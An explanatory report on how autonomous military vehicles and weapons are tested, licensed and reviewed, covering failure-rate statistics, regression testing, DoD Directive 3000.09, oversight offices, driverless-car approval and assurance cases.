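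The two final results are identical, but if B still makes new kinds of mistake at that rate, it had about a 22% chance of passing the final test by luck. A's history gives evidence about these unidentified risks. It supports an upper limit of about 1 in 6,700 on the rate of new kinds of mistake, provided that the last 20,000 trips were as demanding as real use.

How testers found the failures also matters. If deliberate searches found nearly all of A's 40 mistakes, the searches probably work, but if testers came across most of them by accident, there may be many more. A reviewer should also check whether the repairs fix the underlying faults. Making the vehicle slow down at the one crossing where it nearly hit a cyclist removes that failure from the list but leaves the same fault in place at every other crossing.

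### Recording why the machine acted

A clean record is more convincing if the machine did the right thing for the right reason. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, wants testers to know, for example, whether a machine that hit a tree failed to see it or chose to hit it to avoid something worse.

To tell these apart, the Department of Defense recommends cognitive instrumentation, built-in tools that record the machine's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to its decision. Testers then compare the recordings with what Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle, a standard for good behaviour with a way of scoring the machine against it. The oracle can mark the machine down for getting stuck on rough ground without specifying the best route across it.

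Knowing the reasons for a system's behavior helps testers predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tested, as Tate argues in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019). He cites an experimental steering system from the chipmaker NVIDIA. An analysis of which pixels influenced the system showed that it almost ignored the road surface and relied on features that indicate where the road is not. A tester who knew this would want to try it on a road whose edges are covered by snow.

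There may be too many recordings to analyse, and the Department of Defense warns that they may not make an AI component understandable. On a small machine, the instruments can also affect the behaviour they are meant to measure. Tate and Sparrow add that a contractor may see them as an attempt to obtain its trade secrets.

A machine's safeguards can also hide its failures. Tate and colleagues describe a bug in the Boeing 787. The developers had turned a check for misaligned transponder data into part of the software that recovers from misalignment. Nobody monitored this routine during testing, so the developers did not know how often the data went wrong or how long recovery took. Testers of an autonomous vehicle should count every time its run-time monitor steps in, even if the trip ends safely.

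### Three steps for a patrol vehicle

The Department of Defense also recommends task-based certification, which closely resembles licensure. Testers break a mission into tasks, set measures for each, and certify the machine only for the tasks it does well enough, much as an army certifies recruits as they progress through training. For an armed patrol vehicle, driving and firing would be separate tasks, so the vehicle might drive itself for years with its gun locked.

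Suppose the army will let the vehicle drive only if it hits someone on fewer than 1 trip in 100,000. The permissions could widen like this:

| | Fenced range | Supervised convoy | Unsupervised in a named area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | A proof that the vehicle can stop before the fence, brake tests on the real vehicle, and simulated trips | 2,995 trips on the range, with dummies stepping into the road, and no dangerous mistakes; 299 staged mistakes, all caught by supervisors | About 300,000 supervised trips in the area with no dangerous mistakes |
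| Limits | Staff stay behind barriers; 30 km/h | A supervisor with a stop button in the vehicle behind; daylight; 40 km/h | Named roads; only the weather, traffic and speeds that the supervised trips covered |
| Permission ends if | The vehicle crosses the boundary, or its monitor fails to brake in time | It hits someone, or supervisors have to stop it three times in a block of 1,000 trips | It hits someone, nearly does so in a new way, or leaves the permitted conditions |

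The evidence for the convoy shows, with 95% confidence for each limit, that the vehicle makes a dangerous mistake on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000 and that supervisors miss fewer than 1 mistake in 100. Multiplying these limits gives the required 1 in 100,000, but only 90% confidence is guaranteed for the combined limit. It also holds only if supervisors stay as alert as they were in the staged tests, which is doubtful after months with nothing to do.

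Without a supervisor, the vehicle has to meet the limit by itself, which is why it needs 300,000 trips. Fifty vehicles making ten trips a day would take 600 days. The army can use the convoys for real work during that time, which is a large part of licensure's appeal. But whenever a supervisor prevents a collision, the testers have to count a dangerous mistake, even though nobody was hurt. The vehicle should also lead the convoy, because pedestrians will already have moved out of the way of any truck in front of it.

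The army should decide in advance which events will end permission, or officers will be tempted to explain each one away. A vehicle that makes a dangerous mistake on 1 trip in 1,000 would reach the limit of three stops in about 8% of blocks, while a vehicle that does so on 5 trips in 1,000 would reach it in about 88%. Tate and colleagues are less strict about the decision to start using a system. They write that developers, testers and users will "know when they see it", a judgement that an outside reviewer has no way to check.

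If one vehicle hits someone, the army should stop all 50, because they all run the same software. Tate and colleagues also suggest recalling a machine when its decisions increasingly depart from the oracle's standard, which might catch a problem before anyone gets hurt.

Testing continues after the army accepts the vehicle. The Department of Defense calls this post-acceptance testing and expects future autonomous systems to need it, since many of the most serious failures are very rare. Testers collect logs and users' reports, run regular trials in difficult conditions, and use red teams to play the enemy and try to make the machine fail. This work takes staff and money, can disrupt operations, and creates data that the army has to protect. For a weapon, enemy jamming may also block data from the most informative missions.

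### How to read a growth curve

The Department of Defense recommends plotting failures over time to see whether a system is improving and when it might be good enough. Reliability engineers often fit a curve of the form

$$N(t) = k\,t^{\beta}$$

where $N(t)$ is the expected total number of failures after $t$ trips. If $\beta$ is 1, the machine is not improving. If $\beta$ is below 1, failures are becoming rarer, and the current failure rate is $\beta N/t$.

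Suppose an early version of the patrol vehicle makes 20 dangerous mistakes in its first 1,000 trips, 40 by trip 4,000 and 80 by trip 16,000. The total doubles whenever the number of trips quadruples, so $\beta$ is one half. The average so far is 1 mistake in 200 trips, but the current rate is 1 in 400. If the trend continues, the rate will fall to 1 in 1,000 after 100,000 trips, or 200 days at 500 trips a day. It will reach 1 in 100,000 only after a billion trips, which would take about 5,500 years. Given that timescale, a manager should change the design instead of waiting for the trend to lower the rate.

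A curve can also improve when the machine does not. Say the vehicle makes a dangerous mistake on 1 trip in 100 among crowds and 1 in 1,000 on empty roads. If half the trips are among crowds, it makes a dangerous mistake on about 1 trip in 180 overall. If the testers then cut the share of crowded trips to a tenth, that falls to about 1 in 530, and the vehicle looks almost three times as safe. The curve gets worse when testers move to harder conditions, so a manager judged by the curve has a reason to keep them from doing so. The Department of Defense warns that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment. Testers can reduce the problem by plotting a separate curve for each set of conditions.

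Developers should also plot serious and minor failures separately. If they fix a hundred cases of needless braking, a combined curve will show improvement even if the vehicle is as likely as ever to hit someone.

### What an update does to old evidence

When the developers release a new version of the driving software after 300,000 clean trips, strictly speaking the new version has no record. Testers can recover some of the old evidence by regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change.

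Repeating 300,000 trips after every software update is impractical, but testers can run the recorded sensor data through the new software and compare its decisions with the old ones. If all the decisions on a trip match, the outcome would have been the same, so the old result still counts. Once a decision differs, the rest of the recording can't be used, because the vehicle would have been somewhere else.

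Suppose the decisions differ on 600 trips. Until the testers repeat those trips on the road or in a simulator they trust, they have to allow for a dangerous mistake on every one of them. The limit on the failure rate is then only about 1 in 470. If they repeat all 600 without a dangerous mistake, they recover the limit of 1 in 100,000. This works only if the developers did not use the same recordings to write or tune the update, so the testers should withhold some recordings from the developers.

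Developers can also limit how much of a system an update affects. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, the separation of safety-critical software from the rest, so that a change to the mission display, for example, needs only light testing. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, in the version Tate and Sparrow quoted in 2018, required regression testing after any change that followed initial operational testing. Testers had to identify any new operating states and test the system's behaviour in each.

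The effects of retraining are harder to contain, because if the developers retrain the vision network to recognise people in rain capes, every weight in it may change. A replay will probably show small differences on thousands of trips, such as braking a tenth of a second later, and someone has to decide which differences matter. The brake tests, the proof about the fence and the library of difficult scenarios are still useful, but the clean trips that depended on the old network count as evidence only as far as the replay supports them.

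It is even harder to build up evidence about machines that keep learning in use. The Department of Defense describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might be a serious handicap in a desert. It also warns that a machine may gradually forget its training for rare but important situations, and that any test result describes the machine only at the time of the test. If each of the 50 vehicles learns from its own trips, the army will soon have 50 different systems and can no longer simply add up their records. Tate and colleagues suggest retesting such machines periodically or after particular events. If a machine does worse, the army might have to restore the version it first accepted.

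### Who pays for a test plan with no fixed length?

A program office has to estimate in advance how long development will take and what it will cost. Pentagon budgeting assumes that experimentation is largely over once a program passes Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering development. Tate and Sparrow argue that an autonomous system will still need an unknown number of cycles of testing, diagnosis and redesign after that point. They conclude that standard estimates will always be too low.

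Suppose each cycle takes three months and has a 40% chance of being the last. The average is two and a half cycles, but a manager who budgets for three would run out of money about one time in five, and one program in 13 would need more than five cycles, or 15 months. Tate and Sparrow recommend updating the estimate throughout the program, but they say political and organisational incentives discourage this. A manager who reports a rising estimate may put her program at risk.

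Licensure lets the army use a vehicle for some tasks before testing is complete. But the army has to pay for testing throughout the vehicle's life, and Tate and colleagues point out that changing a requirement means redoing the engineering and then earning the permissions again.

The Pentagon's newer software rules are meant to avoid one large test at the end. The Department of Defense's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) asks testers to help define what counts as "done" for each sprint, a short, fixed period of work. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September under the department's new name, tells operational testers to work within the automated systems that build and release software. They must accept validated automated test results and data from machines in use if these are close enough to real operations.

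Developers increasingly use AI to write this software. According to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026), the Pentagon instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The army has gone further in changing how it buys software. A July memo makes a faster purchasing route mandatory and requires testers to work in parallel with developers and accept contractors' test data when feasible, according to MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery*.

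These rules should shorten the wait for test results, but fast results are not necessarily strong evidence. Running the same 500 scenarios every night for a year does not produce 182,500 independent trials, especially if the developers adjust the software until it passes. A contractor that supplies its own test data may also leave out the failures, so the army should ask for the complete log.

Frequent updates also make it harder to show that failures are rare. If the army updates the patrol vehicles' driving software every month, each version will make about 15,000 trips, enough to support a limit of only 1 in 5,000. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the other 95% of the evidence has to come from earlier versions. In peacetime, the army could update the maps every week and leave the driving software alone for a year or two. But in a war, an enemy may find a flaw in that software, and a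 commander may have to choose between an old version with a known flaw and a new one with hardly any record.

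## Who outside the program office has to be persuaded, and what do they ask for?

Senior officials may have to approve a new version of an autonomous weapon before a commander can send it into battle, depending on the weapon and the change. Testers, safety engineers and lawyers also examine it, and Congress pays for it. These groups want different kinds of evidence, and not all of them can keep the weapon from being used.

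| Reviewer | What the reviewer decides | Evidence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review (three top Pentagon officials) | Whether certain autonomous weapons may enter formal development, and later service | Design, test plans and then test results, training, legal review | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Whether the tests were adequate and the weapon effective and suitable | Realistic trials with ordinary troops | Can reject a test plan, but not the weapon |
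| Service weapon safety boards | Whether troops can safely store, carry and fire the weapon | Hazard analyses, safety tests, software safety work | Can object, but a senior official can usually accept the risk |
| Military lawyers | Whether the weapon is lawful | Its design, effects and intended use | Yes, in practice |
| Congress | What to fund, and what the law requires | Reports, hearings, audits | Yes, but seldom over one weapon's test results |

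### The senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that three officials all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which for a major program begins at Milestone B. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs three approvals again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering.

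In the first review, the officials mostly examine the design and the plans. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or request input from an operator. The weapon's design and the way troops will use it must account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The officials also want a preliminary legal review and a test plan whose standard matches the harm an unintended attack could do.

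By the second review, the reviewers want testers to have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and to have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also want someone ready to monitor the weapon in service for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

The Department of Defense gives no required failure rate or confidence level. Tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and that failures are rare and limited in their effects. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but it doesn't define "acceptable". The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a threshold, two groups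 of officials could follow the rules and still reach opposite decisions about the same 30,000 clean patrols.

### Which weapons escape the senior review

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch are in this category.
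- Weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only equipment as targets, not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

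"Equipment" can include a boat or a truck with people in it. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles, so a driverless supply truck needs no senior review, even though it could run people over.

The armed robot that patrols a perimeter and can fire at people would need both reviews. It would need neither if it fired only at drones attacking the base and an operator could stop it, or if a person chose every target. These exemptions are sensible up to a point. A mistaken shot at a drone is less likely to kill a civilian, but it could still bring down a friendly aircraft.

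A new version of an approved weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive does not specify how much change is too much, so it is unclear whether a retrained vision network would need a new review. A working group with members from the reviewers' offices will advise a military service that asks, but program staff may not ask if they wrongly believe their weapon is exempt.

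The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the services must still test the weapon and have lawyers review it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through it, seven years after the first version of the directive. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. In 2026 another official said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Perhaps hardly any weapon has needed the review, or perhaps the department keeps its reviews secret. Either way, the public has no example of a weapon that the reviewers turned down, or of the evidence that satisfied them.

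### Testing duties that cover the exempt weapons too

Escaping the senior review does not excuse a program from testing. The Department of Defense applies its testing rules to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon that the directive covers, whichever purchasing route the program takes. The service that owns the weapon has to:

- check the hardware and software, including against cyberattack
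- run realistic developmental and operational tests, and analyse emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated
- for a weapon that contains AI, show that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data
- watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing.

The 2023 directive still requires regression testing of changes made after initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order tests of each new operating state. If a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need more operational testing.

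These rules suit a weapon with a short list of modes, such as "patrol", "track" and "fire". Retraining the weapon's network could change how it behaves in every mode without changing that list. The directive requires testers to identify "other relevant changes", but much of the job of deciding what is relevant falls to a Director who has lost most of the office's staff.

### The overdue update

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The department had until 3 September to produce it and must then review the directive every year. By early December the department had apparently published no update, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

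Under the memorandum, agencies have to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also make sure, through rigorous testing, that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI. Officials will publish these only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

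A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego warned in a letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026) that a rushed update could compress testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. He also raised a danger that ordinary trials would miss. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally bars American forces from its bases.

The definitions matter as much as the testing rules because they determine which weapons the senior officials review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them instead of starting again. If the new version widened "semi-autonomous" even slightly, more weapons could skip the senior review, even if the review rules stayed the same.

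### The operational test office after the cuts

Congress created the Director's post in 1983, after rifles had jammed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The president nominates the Director and the Senate confirms the nominee, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Because the Director also reports to Congress, a weapon's supporters cannot easily hide a bad result.

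The Director approves the operational test plans for autonomous weapons on the office's oversight list and judges whether the tests give sufficient confidence. The Pentagon can still buy a weapon after an unfavourable report, so the office's influence depends on having enough experts to spot a weak test plan and argue with the people who wrote it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The office would keep 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one senior executive, and would lose its contractors within a week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office had 94 staff at the time, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth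 directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Auditors later gave the starting point as 126 civilian posts, but that figure covered all authorised posts, some of which were presumably vacant.

The auditors work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth in which members of the two armed services committees quoted the GAO's June 2026 audit at length. Some of the test office's remaining staff had taken on more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well. They also had no access to the central test database for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Tate and Sparrow worked, had been running it under contract. The test office now has nearly six programs for each authorised civilian post, up from about two, even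 though it oversees fewer programs.

New kinds of weapon may get even less attention. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of about 110 programs on the "middle tier", a faster purchasing route for prototypes and quick production. GAO raised the concern that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing. By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website.

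GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. It did not show that any particular weapon is worse as a result, which would be difficult because the people who would have documented the shortfalls have gone. The department has a weaker case, because according to the letter from Senator Warren's office and other lawmakers' offices, it had still given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026, a year after making them. A defence law for fiscal year 2026 now requires the department to request enough money for the Director to do the job.

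### Safety boards and lawyers

Each military service also has specialists who check that a weapon will not hurt the people who handle it. The navy set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a fire on the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 sailors in 1967. The air force has a board for non-nuclear munitions, and the army has boards for fuzes and ignition systems.

These boards ask for hazard analyses and for tests such as dropping or heating a munition. They also review the software safety work that MIL-STD-882E requires, for which the navy's board has a separate panel. They are in a good position to check whether the armed robot's gun could fire when nobody has activated it. They have a much harder time judging whether an activated robot will tell a farmer from a fighter, because that depends on trials of the vision software in realistic scenes. If a board objects,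 the program usually has to fix the problem or get a sufficiently senior official to accept the risk.

When several services buy the same weapon, their boards can each examine the same evidence. The Pentagon has a process for joint reviews, and a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons goes further by barring repeat safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

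Lawyers have to decide whether the weapon is legal. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never ratified it, but the Department of Defense has required similar reviews since the 1970s and tells the services to get one whenever they buy or modify an autonomous weapon.

Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the lawyers consider whether a weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned class. An inherently indiscriminate weapon is, roughly, one that troops cannot aim at a particular military target. A robot that wrongly attacks someone on 1 in 10,000 patrols would probably pass, and one that does so on 1 in 500 might too, since it still aims at the right target nearly every time. The review can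 therefore rule out the worst weapons, but it sets no limit on the failure rate.

Lawyers can approve the robot on conditions, for example that troops use it only where there are few civilians. This makes the review more useful, but the lawyers then rely on the testers to have covered those conditions. If the robot has never patrolled in dust, lawyers can't predict how it will behave there any better than anyone else can.

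### What Congress can see

Congress controls the money and writes the laws on testing. In 2023 and 2024 it passed laws that require the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees about changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members may therefore know much more than the public, but they still depend on what the Pentagon reports, so they also send auditors.

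In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" policy, a set of principles and tasks meant to make military AI safe and trustworthy. The department had reported 378 uses of AI. GAO selected ten to survey, including automatic target recognition, and received one response for each.

Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in real operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

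Ten selected projects cannot represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. The six that had identified risks are not necessarily the worst, since a team that has found none in a target-recognition system may not have looked very hard. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because someone has to arrange it before the system goes into service.

The official who led the review told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules. That is true of military AI in general, but Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy, and the senior officials have to verify this. If any of the four unaligned projects is an autonomous weapon that needs the senior review, its program has to fix the problem before it can get approval.

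The division responsible for Responsible AI has few people available to help. It had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the strategy's 64 tasks were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to address the division's staffing and give the council a charter.

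### A command that buys its own weapons

The Pentagon is also reorganising how it buys autonomous weapons. A July 2026 memo created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leaders (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". The command would combine buying with operations and move decisions and money closer to frontline units (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*).

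On 30 November, the project's leaders set out a timetable, which Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They want the command to begin work by October 2027 and planned to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass a law, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers. Neither the command's mission statement nor the milestones Vincent reported make anyone responsible for independent testing.

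Special Operations Command, which also buys some of its own equipment, is a possible model for the new command. Directive 3000.09 gives its commander the same duties the services have to test autonomous weapons and obtain legal reviews. The updated directive could extend those duties to the new command.

But this would not make its testing independent. Putting buyers and users together helps because soldiers who have to stand next to a robot want it to work and can report problems within days. They also want it as soon as possible, and they have more reason to worry about a robot that misses an enemy than about one that sometimes shoots a civilian, so somebody outside the command has to look for mistaken attacks on civilians.

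### Who approves a driverless car?

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, does not approve them before sale. The standards cover matters such as brakes and crash protection, but none requires an automated driving system to pass a test of how well it drives.

The regulator acts mainly after something has gone wrong. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order a recall. The maker needs the regulator's approval in advance only for an exemption from a standard, for example to leave out a required part.

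States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and some ask for much more than others. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, but the state relies largely on the company's own statements that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if something fails.

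Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain's transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must also take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with permits for passenger services available earlier. The local licensing authority has to agree to any service that resembles a taxi, so Transport for London could block one in London.

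Many other countries, including Britain and the members of the European Union, use United Nations vehicle rules under a 1958 agreement. A national authority approves each type of vehicle or system before sale, and the other countries that apply the same rule accept its approval. UN Regulation 157, for example, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The authority, or a technical service it appoints, audits how the maker manages safety and then tests the car on a track and the road.

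The UN's vehicle forum has also drafted broader rules for automated driving systems, with a safety case, an audit of the maker, tests, and monitoring after sale. One version is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles, and another is for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. The safety requirements are similar, but only the first version requires an authority to be convinced by the evidence before a car goes on sale.

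Relying on recalls is easier to defend for cars than it would be for weapons. When a driverless car hits someone in San Francisco, there are usually witnesses, police and a recording, and the regulator hears about it quickly. After a wrongful attack in a war zone, the army may not find out for months, or ever, that the dead man was a farmer.

### Do more reviewers add knowledge?

Program managers have good reasons to want a weapon to pass. Suppose the armed robots have a flaw that will cause one wrongful attack every 20 years on average across the whole fleet. A manager who moves on after three years has an 86% chance of leaving before it happens. If she stops to fix the flaw, the delay and the cost appear in her next report. This can affect how hard even an honest manager looks for flaws.

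Outsiders can also find hazards that the program's own team would never think of. If they search independently, they can even estimate how many hazards both teams have missed. Say the program's testers find 20 serious flaws and an outside team finds 15, of which 12 are on both lists. The outsiders found 12 of the program's 20, or 60%. If their 15 are also about 60% of all the flaws, the total is

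$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25.$$

Together, the two teams have found 23 different flaws, so about two remain. The program's testers could not have made this estimate alone. It is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, but most programs don't have even a rough estimate of their unidentified risks.

The estimate is unreliable if the outsiders start from the program's list. They might then confirm 15 of its 20 flaws and find nothing new. The formula would give a total of 20, with none remaining, even though the outsiders had only checked flaws the program already knew about.

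The best argument against layered review is that it can delay a weapon without adding any trials. If five offices read the same test report one after another, and each takes two months, the weapon arrives ten months later. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth complained that the department's staffing and committee cycles take months or years. He considers moving too slowly a greater danger than imperfect AI. A program could answer part of his complaint by having the five offices read the report at the same time, which would save eight months without removing any of them.

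Reviewers also cause more delay when programs involve them late. If an outside tester first sees the robot when the design is finished, even a simple objection can mean months of rework. According to a lawmakers' letter from the Office of Senator Warren, GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies for its two biggest purchasing routes largely failed to reflect the practice of involving testers early. Some of the delay that programs blame on independent testing therefore comes from their own schedules.

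The Pentagon has a good case for cutting reviews in which one office rereads what another has already approved, but a much weaker one for cutting the operational test office. That office's Director can refuse to approve a test plan until the program adds trials it would prefer not to run.

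## How does an assurance case let outsiders check the argument?

An assurance case is a document that states a claim about a system and argues for it step by step from the evidence. Without that argument, a reviewer outside the program office may receive a proof, test reports and a hazard log, all accurate, and still not know whether together they justify arming the vehicle. Engineers call the document a safety case if the claim is about safety. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that railway engineers have had to write safety cases for many years and that ISO 26262 requires them for cars.

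Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, define the main parts of an assurance case. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system, evidence is the facts that justify a claim, and the argument is the reasoning that links them. An assumption is a claim made without justification. The case also needs a context, which is the version of the system and the operating conditions that the claim covers. Writers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

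### A small case for an armed vehicle

Suppose a program is building an assurance case to show that its armed patrol vehicle will not fire while outside its permitted area. The top claim is that the vehicle will break this rule on fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions. The context is one version of the vehicle and its software, in named areas, at up to 40 km/h. The program needs another case for where the bullets land, because a vehicle just inside the boundary could shoot someone beyond it.

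A simple electronic lock, separate from the driving and vision software, prevents the gun from firing unless the vehicle's measured position is at least 30 metres inside the boundary. The engineers allow for a position error of 15 metres. The lock may take a second to respond, and at 40 km/h the vehicle covers 11 metres in that time. The two distances add up to 26 metres, so the 30-metre margin is wide enough.

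| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The lock closes before the vehicle leaves the area if the position error is at most 15 m | A proof about the lock's software, and timing tests on real locks | The vehicle never exceeds 40 km/h |
| The position error exceeds 15 m on fewer than 1 in 20,000 missions | 60,000 unarmed test drives without a larger error | The drives are independent and resemble real missions |
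| A closed lock fails to hold on fewer than 1 in 40,000 missions | 120,000 simulated missions' worth of wear on a test rig, without a failure | The rig reproduces the heat, dust and vibration of real use |
| The lock closes if an enemy sends false satellite signals | 5,000 simulated attacks, 100 of them repeated live | The enemy has no method that the simulation lacks |
| The vehicle carries the right map | A second person checks every map before a mission | The two people do not make the same mistake |

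Adding the two measured limits gives 3 in 40,000, or about 1 in 13,300. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the sum has at least 90%. That leaves 1 in 40,000 for everything else that could go wrong. The row about false signals is the weakest, because testers can find flaws by simulating attacks but can't use the simulations to predict how often an enemy will find a new method.

The addition also works only if the table covers every way the gun could fire outside the area. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call a statement like this a side-claim, and they want writers to state and justify it openly. They also want each step to be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if its subclaims and side-claim are true. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, something is missing, and the gap may hide a danger.

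An assurance case states what testers measured separately from the conclusion it is meant to support. The testers measured 60,000 drives without a large error. The intended conclusion is that large errors will be rare on real missions, which follows only if the drives resemble those missions. A reviewer who sees the two statements side by side knows to ask whether they do.

### What happens to a doubt

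*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires writers to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the case, and to record how they dealt with each one. A defeater can cast doubt on a claim itself or on the link between the claim and its evidence. A recording of the vehicle firing outside its area would cast doubt on the claim. The link is open to doubt because all the test vehicles use the same satellites, so one satellite fault could affect hundreds of drives at once. The position claim might still be true, but the 60,000 drives would support it less well than the table suggests.

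In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain that an open defeater makes the claim it affects "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the argument. In their example, an electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all fine. Someone objects that the bulb might soon burn out. The electrician cannot claim that the light is satisfactory until he has dealt with the objection.

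The vehicle's engineers could resolve a defeater in three ways, and the first is to refute it. For example, if a reviewer suspects that the test drives avoided woods, where trees can block satellite signals, the engineers might use the logs to show that 15% of the drives were in woodland, the same share as for planned missions.

If the doubt turns out to be right, the engineers have to change the case and perhaps the vehicle. For example, a round left in a very hot barrel can go off without anyone pulling the trigger. The lock blocks the firing signal but not the heat, so the side-claim was false. They could switch to a gun that keeps its chamber empty between bursts, and record the reason in the case.

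Writers can also accept a doubt as a remaining risk if it is small enough. Suppose a stray particle from space could corrupt the lock's memory and open it on one mission in a million. Twenty-five doubts of that size would use up the remaining 1 in 40,000. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require writers to consider whether minor doubts add up. They also do not let writers accept a doubt that is significant by itself.

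A reviewer saves time if the writers have already recorded and answered her objection. She can also see what they worried about, which helps her judge how hard they looked for problems.

### What understanding adds to testing

Trials alone could not support a limit of 1 in a billion missions for the lock, just as they could not for an airliner. The engineers would also need good reasons to believe that the lock has no faults.

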